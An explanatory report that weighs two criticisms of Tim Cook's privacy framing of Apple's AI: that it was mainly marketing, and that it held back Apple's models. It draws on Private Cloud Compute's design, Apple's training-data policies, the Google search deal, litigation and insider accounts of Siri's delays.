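# Critics of Tim Cook's privacy framing of AI: the marketing charge and the capability charge

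## Cook's privacy claim for AI and the two charges against it

Tim Cook joined Apple in 1998 and was its chief executive from 2011 until the end of August 2026. Apple (2026) announced in April that he would step down. John Ternus, until then head of hardware engineering, took over on 1 September, and Cook became executive chairman of the board. Cook now works mainly on relations with governments and says he is "not meddling" in his successor's job (Rechsteiner, 2026, *Tim Cook über John Ternus*).

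For much of his tenure, Cook argued that privacy is a right and that Apple, unlike its rivals, respects it. When Apple moved into generative AI (software that produces text, images or sound on request), he made the same argument and presented privacy as a large part of what made Apple's approach the careful one. Two groups of critics dispute this. One makes the marketing charge, that the privacy stance on AI serves Apple's brand and competitive position rather than a principle. The other makes the capability charge, that Apple's privacy rules made its AI models worse, or later, than they would have been.

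### The claim in Cook's words

Cook's privacy argument began as an attack on advertising. In June 2015 he spoke remotely to a Washington event held by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a non-profit. He said that some of Silicon Valley's most successful companies were "gobbling up everything they can learn about you" to make money from it. Fortune took the unnamed companies to include Facebook, Google and Twitter, and read a passage about family photos as a criticism of Google's new Photos service. In the speech, Cook referred to a "fundamental right to privacy" and based it partly on the American constitution. By 2019 he was calling privacy a "fundamental human right", and Apple was still using that phrase in its announcement of April 2026.

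Siri, Apple's voice assistant, looked weak beside its competitors, and some analysts attributed this to Google and Facebook collecting far more data about their users. Cook answered this objection on an earnings call in October 2016. iMore's *Tim Cook* quotes him as calling the idea that people must give up privacy to have AI do something for them "a false trade-off", though he allowed that avoiding it "might take more thinking". Two years later, he told Vice News more bluntly that companies are telling you "a bunch of bunk" when they say they need all of your data to improve their service (Meyer, 2018, *‘It’s a Bunch of Bunk.’*).

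In November 2019 he repeated the point about machine learning in general. Vanian (2019), in *Apple CEO Tim Cook on the False Tradeoffs in Data Collection*, noted that Cook did not explain how a system trained on little data could match one trained on an enormous amount. Some researchers, including Andrew Ng, expected that future systems would learn from less, but Apple says its own large models were trained on trillions of items. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, had given a better answer earlier, which iMore also quotes. He joked that a company that wants to teach a computer what mountains look like can find pictures of them without going through anyone's personal photo library. On this view, Apple needs plenty of data but gets it from somewhere other than its users. This position is easier to defend than Cook's, but it is narrower, because records of how people actually talk to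 an assistant are harder to get than pictures of mountains.

Apple announced Apple Intelligence, its set of generative AI features, in June 2024. Cook gave an interview that week to the video reviewer Marques Brownlee, and Laptop Mag's *Generative AI was never off the table* (2024) gives the main passages. Cook said privacy was central to "our thrust into AI" and that Apple would not wait for legislation before acting on it. He answered the complaint that Apple was late by saying the company had always meant to pursue generative AI, but thoughtfully, and in ways "less likely to create issues". Critics have found it hard to say whether they are criticising Apple's caution, lateness or privacy claim, partly because Cook discussed all three together.

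By 2026 Cook was defending the claim by describing Apple's engineering. In a March interview with ABC for Apple's fiftieth anniversary, he said Apple does "as much as possible on the device" and sends what the device cannot answer to "a big device in the sky" (Najib, Simon and Brady, 2026, *Tim Cook talks Apple's 50th anniversary, future of AI and privacy*).

### How a request travels

Suppose a user asks Siri to find the restaurant a friend named in a message and to write back accepting. On a phone with Siri AI, the rebuilt assistant that Apple released in September 2026, the request goes to a layer of software called the system orchestrator. It can search an index of the user's personal content, take account of what is on the screen, and call up actions inside apps, as Craig Federighi explained to reporters in June in a talk that 9to5Mac's *Craig Federighi details Apple’s collaboration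 with Google for Siri AI* sets out at length. Models on the phone interpret the speech, and for some requests they do everything else as well. Apple never receives the words during this on-device processing, but the assistant does need extensive access to the phone. In *How to Limit What Apple’s New Siri AI Can Access*, Thorin Klosowski (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, grants that the new Siri is more useful but considers the deeper access a drawback.

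The largest models will not run on a phone, which has limited memory and battery power, so Apple sends harder requests to Private Cloud Compute, its server system for AI. Apple's messaging service uses end-to-end encryption to pass along messages the company cannot read, but a model has to read a request to answer it. Computing directly on encrypted data is possible in principle, but when Apple published its design, the security firm Trail of Bits concluded in *PCC* (2024) that the technique did not yet scale to large language models.

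Apple therefore tried to build a server that can read a request but cannot keep it. Its engineers describe the steps in Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a technical post from June 2024:

1. The phone obtains a short list of available servers and checks a cryptographic certificate for each. It refuses any server whose software does not match a version in a public log.
2. The phone encrypts the request so that only those servers can open it. The machines that direct traffic in the data centre do not hold the keys.
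3. The request passes through a relay that another company runs, which hides the phone's internet address. Apple's traffic machines cannot tell whose request it is, so an attacker who had taken over one server could not steer a chosen person's requests towards it.
4. The server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data.

Administrators cannot log in to these servers remotely, and the servers have no general-purpose logging, so staff cannot look at a request even to repair a fault. Apple also promised to publish the software for outside researchers to inspect. In 2026 it extended the system to Google's data centres for the most demanding tasks. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes the requirements as unchanged.

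However, Cook's "as much as possible on the device" is a looser claim than it sounds. Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy* (October 2026 version) explains that Private Cloud Compute may analyse a Siri AI request to decide how best to answer it, and may then leave the work to the phone. In that case, the request has already gone to a server before the phone handles it. If Apple's design works as described, this exposes nothing, but the protection comes from the server's design rather than from the data staying on the phone.

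Some requests leave Apple's system altogether. Users can turn on an extension, off by default, that sends questions to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. Siri asks before sending anything unless the user names ChatGPT or has turned off the confirmation.

### Request privacy and training data

All of this concerns who can read a request while a computer is answering it, and whether a copy is kept. Whether a company trains its models on people's data is a separate matter. A company could keep every request confidential and still train on data that its users agreed to give, or it could keep requests in readable logs for years and never train on them.

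The ChatGPT extension shows the two coming apart. In Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy*, the company sets out different terms for the same question sent to the same model. If the user has no ChatGPT account, OpenAI must not store the question, unless the law requires it, and must not train on it. If the user has signed in, OpenAI's own policies apply, and it may do both. Apple's other routes differ in a similar way:

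| Route | Who holds the content | Use in training |
|---|---|---|
| On the device | The user's phone | None, unless the user opts in |
| Private Cloud Compute | The server, until it has answered | None, unless the user opts in |
| Search query through Siri | Apple, which stores it | Apple uses it to improve Search and Siri, unless the user turns this off |
| ChatGPT without an account | OpenAI, only to answer | OpenAI must not train on it |
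| ChatGPT with an account | OpenAI, which may log it | OpenAI may train on it |

Apple keeps some facts about Siri requests in any case, such as the category of the request and whether it succeeded. It files them under a random identifier that changes several times an hour, may hold them for up to two years, and may use them to fine-tune Siri, Search and speech recognition. Apple has therefore always learned something from its users. Its firmest promise covered foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind many of its features. In a disclosure dated 1 January 2026, Apple (2026) stated that it did not use customers' private personal data or their interactions to train these models, and listed its sources: public web pages, licensed and open-source data, user studies, and synthetic (computer-generated) data. Miller (2026) reported in *iOS 27 adds new opt-in setting for sharing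 data* that since September Apple has asked people who turn on Siri AI whether it may use their text and audio for foundation models too.

Cook's replies over the years shifted between the two questions. His 2016 remark was about giving up privacy to have AI "do something for you", which is mostly a matter of requests, and Private Cloud Compute is a serious answer to it. His 2018 and 2019 remarks were about whether better AI needs more user data, which no server design can answer. The opposite confusion is to treat a prompt asking for training data as evidence that Apple's servers leak.

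The capability charge is mainly about training data, but protecting requests might also limit what the AI can do. Small models on a phone can do less than large ones in a data centre, and engineers have a harder time diagnosing failed requests they cannot see.

### Motive and effect

The marketing charge concerns Apple's motive. A company can keep every privacy promise it makes only because those promises sell phones, so proof that Private Cloud Compute works as described would not answer the charge. Meyer noted in 2018 that Apple makes its money from expensive devices while Google depends on targeted advertising, and that the privacy regulation Cook was then cautiously endorsing would probably hurt his competitors more than Apple. Critics build on these facts. *Apple unveils new AI features with privacy focus at last developers conference* (2026), a Press Trust of India report in The Pioneer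 on Apple's June 2026 developer conference, describes the company as still catching up in AI and stressing privacy to distinguish itself. Apple hardly denies that privacy is an advantage. Its announcement of Cook's departure credits him with a standard of protection that sets the company apart from the rest of the industry, in the same sentence that calls privacy a human right, though people do sometimes sincerely believe in principles that also make them money.

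The capability charge is that Apple's privacy rules made its models worse than they would have been. Apple's reasons do not matter to this charge, since rules that Cook adopted from pure conviction could have held back the models just as much as rules adopted for advertising. AppleInsider's *Apple has altered course on using customer data to train its AI* (2026) states flatly that Apple "realistically needs customer data" to make Siri AI work well. The charge is hard to prove because nobody has seen the models that a less restrictive Apple would have built. The long delays to Siri are consistent with it, but software is late for many reasons.

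The two charges are in tension. If the privacy rules set Apple back years in the most important technology of the decade, they begin to look like something the company was willing to make sacrifices for, which makes them harder to dismiss as mere marketing. Someone could still press both charges by arguing that Apple may have underestimated how much the rules would hold it back when it adopted them. Alternatively, Apple may have judged correctly that a weaker assistant would lose it less than a trusted brand would earn. That is not far-fetched, since the company took in more than $416 billion in its 2025 fiscal year, when its AI was widely thought to be behind.

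The best evidence that Cook was sincere about privacy would be that Apple sacrificed AI capability for it, but he spent years denying that there was any such trade-off. If he was right, privacy required little of Apple beyond some extra thinking, so its willingness to protect privacy is weak evidence of its principles. If the trade-off is real, Apple may deserve credit for accepting it. Cook would then have been wrong about AI and data, but he could still have been sincere.

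No kind of evidence bears equally on both questions. Business conduct is evidence of motive, especially when principle and profit conflict. Apple's privacy advertising shows that the company thinks privacy sells, but a sincere company might think so too. A decision to give up revenue for privacy, or privacy for revenue, would be stronger evidence. Such conduct reveals almost nothing about the quality of a model.

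Current and former employees who speak anonymously can describe decisions made inside the company. An engineer may know that a team asked for certain data and that a privacy reviewer refused, and may have heard the reasons. Such an account is direct evidence of a constraint, and sometimes of a motive. It is weaker evidence of the constraint's effect, because the engineer has not seen the model that the missing data would have produced, and people whose projects went badly have some interest in blaming the rules. Readers usually cannot check who is speaking or how close they were to the decision.

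Technical documents are the easiest to test, at least in part. Trail of Bits read Apple's design and called it "exceptional", but also pointed out that the servers must handle unencrypted data. Researchers can compare published server software with what Apple promised. The statement about training data is harder to check because it is a summary that rests on Apple's word. Documents can establish which data Apple allowed itself to use and when that rule changed, but other evidence is needed to show how much better the models would have been without the rule and why Apple chose it.

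## Evidence from Apple's business and conduct: privacy as marketing

### The charge and its business logic

The marketing charge is older than generative AI. In 2015, Cook gave a speech about companies that collect as much data as they can. Within days, Mathew Ingram (2015), in *Tim Cook’s attack on Google and Facebook masks a massive blind spot*, attributed the speech to the difference between Apple's business model and those of Google and Facebook. When companies make their money in opposite ways, he wrote, "it's tempting to paint a competitor's strategy as a moral failing". He thought Cook was mostly addressing people who already owned Apple products, and he asked why Apple didn't just build a better photo service than Google's.

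Apple earns most of its money from devices, so records of what buyers later search for or say to Siri add little revenue. Google and Facebook can use such records to show each advertisement to the people most likely to respond. A promise of privacy therefore costs Apple far less revenue than it would cost either rival, which is why critics call privacy a moat, meaning a lasting advantage that competitors cannot easily match.

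This logic fits advertising better than it fits AI. An assistant improves when its makers can study what people ask it, so even a company that sells no advertising has a use for the data. Ingram saw this in 2015. He found Google's services creepy but better than Apple's, because Google knew where he was and what was on his calendar, and he thought it "facile" of Cook to suggest that Google collected such data only for advertisers. He predicted that Apple would either stay behind for good or have to take back what Cook had said. If he was right about the services, refusing data did hurt Apple, by making its products worse rather than by directly reducing its revenue.

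Apple has also moved some way into advertising, its rivals' business. PPC Land, an online advertising trade publication, observed in June 2026 that paid promotion in the App Store was growing while Apple again centred its AI pitch on privacy.

### Selling privacy

Apple has advertised privacy since at least January 2019, when it put up a billboard in Las Vegas during a large electronics show that read "What happens on your iPhone, stays on your iPhone". A television campaign with the slogan "Privacy. That's iPhone" followed in March. Gizbot's *What WWDC 2026 Quietly Changed About Trusting Apple With Your Data* calls privacy Apple's "most powerful marketing line" and the reason many people chose the more expensive phone. The billboard's claim no longer fully holds, because Apple Intelligence sends its harder requests to a data centre. Apple now has to make the more complicated argument that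 data is also safe after it leaves the iPhone.

In May 2026, a month before Apple showed the rebuilt Siri, MacRumors' *iOS 27* summarised a report by Mark Gurman of Bloomberg. Gurman wrote that Apple knew people thought it had fallen behind and planned to present privacy as its main advantage over other AI companies. One example was a setting that deletes conversations with Siri after 30 days or a year. Gurman also expected Apple to say little about Google's part in the new assistant, because people associate Google with advertising and data collection. Macworld's *Revealed* (2026) gave the same account more pointedly, stating that privacy had helped to delay Siri and that Apple would now "spin this into a competitive advantage".

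That is good evidence that Apple saw commercial value in privacy when its AI looked weakest. But it relies on Gurman's unnamed sources, and his forecast about Google was at best half right, since Craig Federighi explained the collaboration to reporters in June. A setting that deletes conversations also benefits users, whatever Apple hoped to gain by advertising it.

Apple may well profit from marketing privacy in AI, even with the weaker product. EMARKETER's *Siri’s privacy-first AI upgrade gives Apple a trust advantage* says Apple's restraint has built trust and loyalty but is partly to blame for its weaker AI. The research firm still expects Siri to overtake Google's Gemini in voice-assistant users in 2027, and gives consumer trust as one possible reason, alongside the close fit between Apple's hardware and software.

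### Google's payments

Katie Paul directs the Tech Transparency Project, a research group that investigates large technology companies. A month before Apple announced Apple Intelligence, Paul (2024) accused the company of hypocrisy in *Apple says privacy is a ‘core value.’ Tim Cook shouldn’t compromise it*. Her main evidence was the money Apple receives from Google.

Safari, Apple's web browser, sends searches to Google unless the user has chosen another search engine. Google pays Apple a share of the revenue from the advertisements it shows beside the results. The two companies had tried to keep the terms secret, but the US government's antitrust case against Google revealed them. A Google witness put Apple's share at 36 percent, and court documents showed that Google paid Apple $20 billion in 2022, up from a reported $18 billion the year before.

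The payments weaken the contrast between Apple, which sells devices, and companies that sell advertising. Apple earns more from the deal when Google sells more search advertising, so Apple has a large stake in the business Cook was condemning. Paul thought this made the billboard slogan "ring hollow".

Apple argued that Google was the best choice for users. Eddy Cue, the executive who negotiated the latest version of the deal, testified that there "wasn't a valid alternative", and in a 2018 interview Cook called Google's search engine "the best" and pointed to the privacy settings in Apple's browser. That is a fair reason to make Google the default, but it does not explain why Apple takes more than a third of the advertising revenue. A company that put privacy first might also have offered users a choice of search engines during phone setup.

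Paul's other evidence is weaker. She cites a 2021 report by The Information, a technology news site, that Apple was the largest corporate customer of Google's cloud storage. But a company that encrypts its files and keeps the keys can store them with a supplier without letting the supplier read them.

She also warned that an AI partnership would tie Apple to Google's methods, and noted that Google had quietly widened its privacy policy in 2023 so it could use more data for training. Apple later built Siri AI with Google's Gemini technology. The search deal shows that Apple is willing to work closely with a company whose data practices it criticises, but not whether Google learns anything from Siri requests.

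### iCloud in China

In February 2018 Apple moved the iCloud accounts of mainland Chinese users to a service run by a state-owned company in Guizhou province, and began keeping the encryption keys for those accounts in China. Chinese law required a local operator. Apple said it had argued against applying the law to iCloud, and that it kept control of the keys. Critics replied that the authorities could now demand data through Chinese courts and officials, without going through the American legal system.

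Apple's handling of stored photos and messages in China matters for AI because a request sent from the phone to a server is only as private as the arrangements around that server. Apple accepted arrangements for iCloud in China that it had opposed, so that it could keep offering the service in one of its largest markets. Refusing would probably have meant shutting iCloud down there, which might not have protected Chinese users better, since many would have moved to local services.

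### The Siri recordings

The case closest to AI involves Siri. In July 2019, six months after Apple put up its Las Vegas billboard, The Guardian reported that contractors were listening to a sample of Siri recordings to grade the assistant's performance. Some of the recordings were accidental, made when Siri mistook another sound for its wake phrase. In August Apple apologised, stopped keeping the audio by default, and began asking users to opt in.

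Users sued, and also alleged that advertisers had profited from what Siri overheard. Apple agreed to pay $95 million without admitting wrongdoing. Fortune (2025) reported the allegations alongside Cook's description of privacy as a "fundamental human right". The settlement offered up to $20 per device. Claimants had to have experienced an unintended Siri activation between September 2014 and the end of 2024, according to AARP (2025), the American organisation for older people.

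Apple responded within a week of the news with *Our longstanding privacy commitment with Siri* (2025), dated 8 January. The company denied that it had ever sold Siri data, let advertisers use it or used it to build marketing profiles. It said it keeps recordings only from users who opt in, and uses them only to improve Siri.

Here Apple flatly denies the advertising allegation, which the plaintiffs never proved at trial. It is more careful about the recordings. It describes its current practice but leaves out the accidental activations and the years before August 2019, when it kept audio without asking. Those years are the stronger evidence for the critics, because Apple was quietly using customers' speech to improve an assistant while advertising privacy. Apple did give up useful data when it later changed the practice, but only after a newspaper had exposed it.

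### The antitrust complaint

Paul accuses Apple of failing to live up to its privacy principle. The US government goes further, accusing Apple of using the principle to keep competitors out. The Justice Department and a group of states sued in March 2024, alleging that Apple illegally maintains a smartphone monopoly. SecureWorld (2024), a cybersecurity publication, describes the claim about privacy as central to the suit.

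The US Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2024) argues that Apple wraps itself in "a cloak of privacy, security, and consumer preferences" to justify anticompetitive conduct, but "selectively compromises privacy and security interests" when it gains financially by doing so. Its examples are weaker security for text messages, more private versions of the app store that Apple offers only to governments and certain companies, and the billions Apple accepts from Google "when more private options are available". The *Complaint* calls Apple's privacy justifications "an elastic shield that can stretch or contract" to suit its business.

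In remarks published by the US Department of Justice, Merrick Garland, then attorney general, added the example of digital wallets. Anyone who puts a bank card into Apple's wallet must share information with Apple that could have passed directly between the customer and the bank. Garland called this one way Apple would make the iPhone "less secure and less private" to protect its monopoly.

Apple responded the same day. KQED quotes a spokesperson as saying that the suit "threatens who we are and the principles that set Apple products apart", and reports the spokesperson's warning that a government victory would set a dangerous precedent for officials designing people's technology. Apple filed its formal answer in July 2025. *Apple slams DOJ lawsuit* (Chance Miller, 2025) reports that the company rejected the allegations in all five areas of the case: apps that bundle many services, streamed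 games, messaging, smartwatches and digital wallets.

AI assistants are not among the five, so the complaint supports the marketing charge only by analogy. Siri AI can search a user's messages and act inside other apps, and a rival assistant would need similar access to compete with it. If Apple refused that access and gave privacy as the reason, it might be protecting its users, its product or both. A similar question has already come up in the European Union, where Apple did not release Siri AI on iPhones and iPads at launch. Apple blames the Digital Markets Act, a law meant to open large platforms to competitors. Holding the feature back made its devices somewhat less appealing to European buyers, but the rules it objects to would also help its rivals, so either sincere concern or commercial calculation could explain the decision.

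No court has yet decided whether Apple's privacy reasons are genuine. Judge Julien Neals refused to dismiss the Justice Department's antitrust case in June 2025. According to the law firm Mintz (2025), Apple had argued that its limits on outside access were reasonable, but the judge found that the government's central allegations deserved further examination. MacRumors' *Apple and DOJ Hold Early Settlement Talks in iPhone Antitrust Case* (2026) reported in July that Apple had made several offers and that its policy changes since 2024 had already addressed many of the complaints. PYMNTS's *Apple Opens Early Settlement Discussions With DOJ* (2026) added that nobody expected a trial before 2027 and that it was unclear whether the states were taking part in the talks.

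Relations have since become less friendly. In September the government plaintiffs opposed Apple's request for more time and called further delay "an acute concern", according to MLex's *Delays in Apple monopolization suit an 'acute concern,' US DOJ, states say* (2026). By 21 October the two sides were also stuck on document collection, according to AppleInsider's *Apple & DOJ antitrust suit reaches impasse over document collection* (2026). The Justice Department believes the past year may have produced new evidence, but the period for collecting documents has ended. Internal documents would be the most useful evidence the case could produce about motive, and a settlement might keep them out of public view.

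### The late Siri features

Another settlement often comes up in the same discussions, although it has nothing to do with privacy. In May 2026 Apple agreed to pay $250 million to American buyers of the iPhone 16 and some iPhone 15 models. The Next Web's *Apple settles the consumer Siri lawsuit for $250m* lists the claims as false advertising and unfair competition under Californian law. Apple had shown a more personal Siri in June 2024 and advertised it heavily when the iPhone 16 went on sale that September. The plaintiffs said the features "did not exist at the time". Catherina Gioino's *Apple promised a smarter Siri, but a lawsuit says it didn’t deliver* (2026) recounts that Apple announced a delay in March 2025 and withdrew the advertisements, which had run for months.

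Apple admitted nothing and said it had settled to stay focused on its products. According to MacRumors' *Siri AI Settlement* (2026), the court gave preliminary approval in July and the final hearing is scheduled for 24 February 2027, with payments to follow some months later. In November, lawyers estimated that claimants would receive at least $61 per phone. A separate shareholder suit, led by South Korea's National Pension Service, alleges that the delays cost investors billions. In May, Apple was asking the court to dismiss it.

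Nobody in the consumer case accused Apple of mishandling data, so the case cannot show that Apple's privacy claims are false. It does count against Cook's explanation in June 2024 that Apple was late to AI because it was being thoughtful. Within months, the company was using unfinished AI features to sell phones, and the rebuilt Siri arrived two years after the iPhone 16. Apple's AI advertising has been unreliable about what its products could do, which is a reason to look for independent checks on its privacy advertising too.

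### Reading motive from conduct

Cook traces Apple's motive for defending privacy to Steve Jobs, who he said had "geared the company to fight for people's privacy", as Jane Thier (2021) reports in *Apple CEO Tim Cook says it was Steve Jobs*. An executive's flattering account of his own company is not strong evidence, but the dates partly support this one. Cook was making the privacy argument in 2015, long before Apple had generative AI, so he cannot have invented it to excuse a late product. The dates are also consistent with the view that privacy has been Apple's brand strategy all along.

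Apple's defenders have a better argument, that profit and principle can favor the same conduct. Immanuel Kant gave the example of a shopkeeper who never overcharges. Honest prices are good for business, so customers cannot tell from the prices alone whether he is honest or merely prudent. Much of Apple's conduct is ambiguous in the same way. Private Cloud Compute, for example, protects users and helps sell phones. Apple is also finding ways to earn money from AI without advertising. MacRumors reported in November 2026 that the company was testing daily limits on Siri AI with paid upgrades. This conduct does not discredit the principle, but it is also not evidence that Apple would keep to it at a loss.

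Evidence that Apple kept a privacy rule at a financial loss would separate the two readings, provided that Apple could foresee the loss and good publicity did not offset it. In 2016 Apple refused to help the FBI unlock an iPhone that one of the San Bernardino attackers had used. Cook took a real political risk, but Paul dates Apple's reputation for privacy to that dispute, so the dispute probably helped the brand.

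In a more recent case, Apple withdrew its strongest encryption option from British users in 2025 after the government secretly demanded access to encrypted iCloud data. Apple also challenged the order, and a tribunal ruled on 19 November 2026 that the challenge could be heard largely in public, according to MacRumors. Apple was willing to fight a government over encryption, but British users lost the protection in the meantime and the company probably lost few sales.

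Much more money was at stake in the Google deal and in China, and both times Apple put its commercial interests first. Together, the cases suggest that Apple cares about privacy, but not when protecting it would cost too much. That would make its commitment weaker than Cook's language of human rights implies, but still more than the advertising critics take it to be. These are only a few cases, however, and Chinese law left Apple little choice.

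In AI, Apple's long refusal to train its foundation models on customers' data is the best candidate for a rule that involved a sacrifice. It would count as one if Apple's executives knew at the time that the rule was making the models worse and kept it anyway.

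## Evidence from insiders: data limits as a brake on Apple's models

### Early testimony, 2016 to 2023

Employees complained about Apple's privacy rules long before the company had a language model that those rules could limit. *'Privacy Czars' Make the Calls at Apple* (2016), a Reuters report carried by Fortune, cites four former employees on how Apple approved new uses of customer data. Any collection of that data needed the consent of a top executive and three specialists known internally as the privacy czars ("policy czars" in MacRumors' retelling). Jane Horvath, a lawyer formerly at Google, handled law and policy. Guy "Bud" Tribble, a veteran of the original Macintosh team, worked with the engineers, and Erik Neuenschwander checked that they kept to what they had agreed, down to lines of code. Debates took at least a month and sometimes more than a year. Apple declined to comment.

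The limits did the most damage to iAd, Apple's advertising network. Its staff wanted to use iTunes data to target advertisements and to tell advertisers which users had seen them. After about a dozen pitches, executives would let them report only how many people had seen an advertisement. "It was so watered down, it wasn't even useful," one of the staff said. Apple announced in January 2016 that it would close the network. Here, unlike in the Google deal or in China, Apple kept a privacy rule that it had every reason to expect would lose it money. But the network was a small loss for a phone maker, and Reuters pointed out that such sacrifices also helped Apple's image.

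The restrictions on Siri were milder. Privacy leaders insisted that Apple store Siri recordings separately from anything that identified the speaker, which a former employee called "a major back-end surgery". That took engineering time, but the team still had the recordings. In 2014 the team updating Spotlight, Apple's search feature, worked with the privacy staff until they found a way to keep search logs that gave the engineers the data they wanted.

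In June 2017 former Siri staff told The Wall Street Journal that Apple's privacy culture was "making it difficult to personalize and improve" the assistant. MacRumors' account of the article also lists complaints about a lack of ambition, the loss of Siri's founders, a leader whose expertise was in search rather than speech, and a long delay in opening Siri to outside developers. The article also cited a test by the marketing firm Stone Temple in which Siri answered 62 percent of 5,000 questions accurately, compared with roughly 90 percent for Google Assistant and Amazon's Alexa.

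The test shows that Siri was behind, but not why. Amazon had less time to collect speech, because it unveiled its speaker when Siri was already three years old. The test also came two years before Apple stopped keeping Siri audio by default.

MacRumors' *Report Details Turmoil Behind Apple's AI Efforts* summarises a paywalled April 2023 report by The Information. The reporter, Wayne Ma, spoke to more than three dozen former Apple employees, who mostly blamed caution and a dysfunctional organisation. Privacy came up chiefly as pressure to run more of Siri on the phone.

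Several of their stories concern data that Apple could have collected but chose not to. Siri's leaders would not invest in tools for analysing how people used the assistant, so engineers could not find out how many people used it or how often. Designers repeatedly rejected a feature that would have let users report problems with answers, because they wanted Siri to appear "all-knowing". Users would have volunteered these reports, so privacy is unlikely to have been the reason for rejecting the feature.

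These employees also described the end of Blackbird, a 2019 project to rewrite Siri in a lighter form and let app developers build its functions. Apple moved hundreds of people from Blackbird to a competing project called Siri X, which aimed only to move Siri's existing processing onto the phone for privacy. A privacy project displaced a more ambitious one, but Blackbird would also have run on the phone, and the two senior leaders behind Siri X were pushing their own work.

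### The reports on Apple Intelligence

Ma returned to the subject in April 2025, a month after Apple postponed the more personal Siri. *How Apple Fumbled Siri's AI Makeover* (2025), a post on the software developer Michael Tsai's blog, collects accounts of this second report. Many of Ma's sources blamed Siri's leaders. The AI group under John Giannandrea, whom Apple had hired from Google in 2018, clashed with Craig Federighi's software group. The plan also kept changing. Apple first meant to build a small model for the phone and a large one for its servers, nicknamed "Mini Mouse" and "Mighty Mouse", then decided to send everything to a single large model in the cloud, and then changed course several more times.

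Neither mjtsai nor The Decoder's *Talent drain and dysfunctional leadership*, which covers the same report, mentions anyone blaming privacy rules for the delay. The Decoder mentions privacy only to note that the single cloud model departed from Apple's preference for local processing.

The following month, Mark Gurman and Drake Bennett of Bloomberg published a long feature, which *Why Apple Still Hasn't Cracked AI* (mjtsai, 2025) excerpts and summarises. Much of the feature concerns bad engineering decisions and sceptical executives. The complaint about data appears in PhoneArena's *Apple employees reveal why its AI failed*, which seems to relay the same feature without naming it. According to people working at Apple, strictness about users' data had drastically slowed model training. PhoneArena contrasts OpenAI, which learns from ChatGPT sessions, with Apple, which refused to train on the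 data of iPhone and Mac users and let websites opt out of its web crawler.

Gurman made the capability charge most directly in his newsletter of May 2026. Macworld quotes him blaming Apple's "more restrictive approach to collecting, analyzing, and using customer information" for much of its failure to catch up. He wrote that Apple often used synthetic data instead, and that its argument that people need not give up personal data for first-rate AI "hasn't always worked out". Gurman has good sources inside the company, but this is a reporter's judgement, and Macworld's account includes no employee who supports it.

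Fewer insiders support the claim that data limits held back Apple's generative AI than the number of articles suggests. If PhoneArena was relaying Bloomberg, the claim rests almost entirely on reporting by Gurman and his colleague. Ma's many sources, who were also close to the work, attributed the problems to management.

### Which limits concern user data

The reports describe several different limits as privacy limits. One is Apple's refusal to train on what people say and do on their devices, which is clearly about user data. Without real user requests, a company has to guess where its assistant fails or pay people to find out. According to PhoneArena, Apple had thousands of analysts in several countries checking its models' output for errors.

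However, OpenAI cannot have trained the first ChatGPT, which took Apple by surprise, on ChatGPT sessions. Apple's refusal to use customers' data therefore better explains why it had trouble catching up than why it fell behind.

Privacy review also concerns user data, but it mostly takes up time. The only detailed description dates from 2016. Facebook and Google also had privacy teams in product development then, though experts told Reuters that Apple's enforcement was stricter. None of the later accounts names a language-model project that reviewers stopped or delayed.

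Apple's crawler collects public web pages and skips sites whose publishers refuse it. This policy respects publishers' wishes and has almost nothing to do with users. It may well have kept good text out of the models' training data, but critics should not blame any such loss on protecting customers.

Apple's preference for small on-device models limits what the assistant can do, but it does not restrict training data, since Apple could train a phone-sized model on any data. Apple also preferred small models for other reasons, including speed, and the switch to a single cloud model shows that the Siri team was willing to abandon that preference.

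In his newsletter, Gurman raised another limit, the automatic deletion of conversations. Macworld noted that chatbots use old conversations as context, so deleting them could make Siri's answers less informed. That would affect Siri even if Apple put no limits on its training data.

### Chips, old code and late interest

The New York Times reported in April 2025 that Apple's data centres had held about 50,000 GPUs, the chips used to train large models, and that these were more than five years old. Microsoft, Google and Meta were buying hundreds of thousands. Giannandrea had asked for more chips early in 2023. Cook agreed to double the team's chip budget, but Luca Maestri, then the finance chief, cut the increase to less than half of that, according to an account mjtsai quotes. The team had to negotiate for computing power from Google and Amazon. A shortage of chips slows training regardless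 of the data, so it would have limited what Apple could do even with a large new supply of user data.

The lack of interest in AI goes back to at least 2014, when colleagues could not convince Federighi of its importance, according to mjtsai's summary of the Bloomberg feature. PhoneArena adds that he changed his mind only after using ChatGPT to write code for a personal project. Giannandrea, who ran AI, told employees that chatbots like ChatGPT did not add much for users. These attitudes explain much of why Apple had nothing comparable to ChatGPT in 2022.

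The 2025 delay has the most specific explanation. To get the new features out quickly, Apple had split Siri in two, with old code for jobs such as setting alarms and new code for requests that draw on personal data. Employees told Bloomberg that individual features looked good, but that serious problems appeared when engineers merged the code and tested it together. Weeks before the planned release, Federighi tried the software on his own phone and was shocked to find that many advertised features, such as finding a driver's licence number by voice, did not work. More user data might have helped Siri understand people, but it is hard to see how it would have helped engineers merge the old and new code.

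Staff departures are harder to weigh. Ruoming Pang, who led Apple's model work, left for Meta in July 2025, and the Financial Times counted about a dozen AI specialists lost to rivals between January and August. Many of them left after Apple had announced the delay, so their departures may be more a result of Apple's problems than a cause. Earlier losses matter more. Before ChatGPT appeared, Cook personally tried to keep a group of search engineers who then went to Google to work on large language models. MacRumors' account of the 2017 report links some departures to the privacy culture, which would make privacy an indirect cause. However, Siri's founders reportedly left because Apple had dropped their vision for the assistant.

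None of these sources isolates the effect of privacy. The next best evidence would be a known failure traceable to a specific data request that Apple refused. The iAd story roughly fits, since Apple rejected a dozen pitches and advertisers were unimpressed. Nobody has told a similar story about Apple's language models. M.G. Siegler, a technology writer quoted by mjtsai, compared the Bloomberg feature with two reports from the previous month and concluded that no one thing or person was to blame.

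The sources' interests don't settle the question either. Executives have as much reason as engineers to blame the rules, because protecting users is a far more flattering explanation for being late than feuding or a reluctance to buy chips. The data limits were probably real and probably slowed some of the work, but the most detailed testimony is about management.

### Gemini or ChatGPT

One reported dispute is relevant to both charges. According to mjtsai's summary of the Bloomberg feature, when Apple was choosing an outside chatbot to offer alongside its own AI, Giannandrea wanted Google's Gemini instead of ChatGPT, citing privacy concerns about OpenAI. He lost to Apple's corporate development team, which handles deals.

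The dispute offers evidence both for and against the marketing charge. Giannandrea, the head of AI, made the privacy argument internally, with no customers to impress, so the principle had some influence inside the company. He lost the argument, but he may not have needed to win it, since Apple's terms with OpenAI for people without an account may have been meant to address his objection. His motives are also open to question because he had come from Google.

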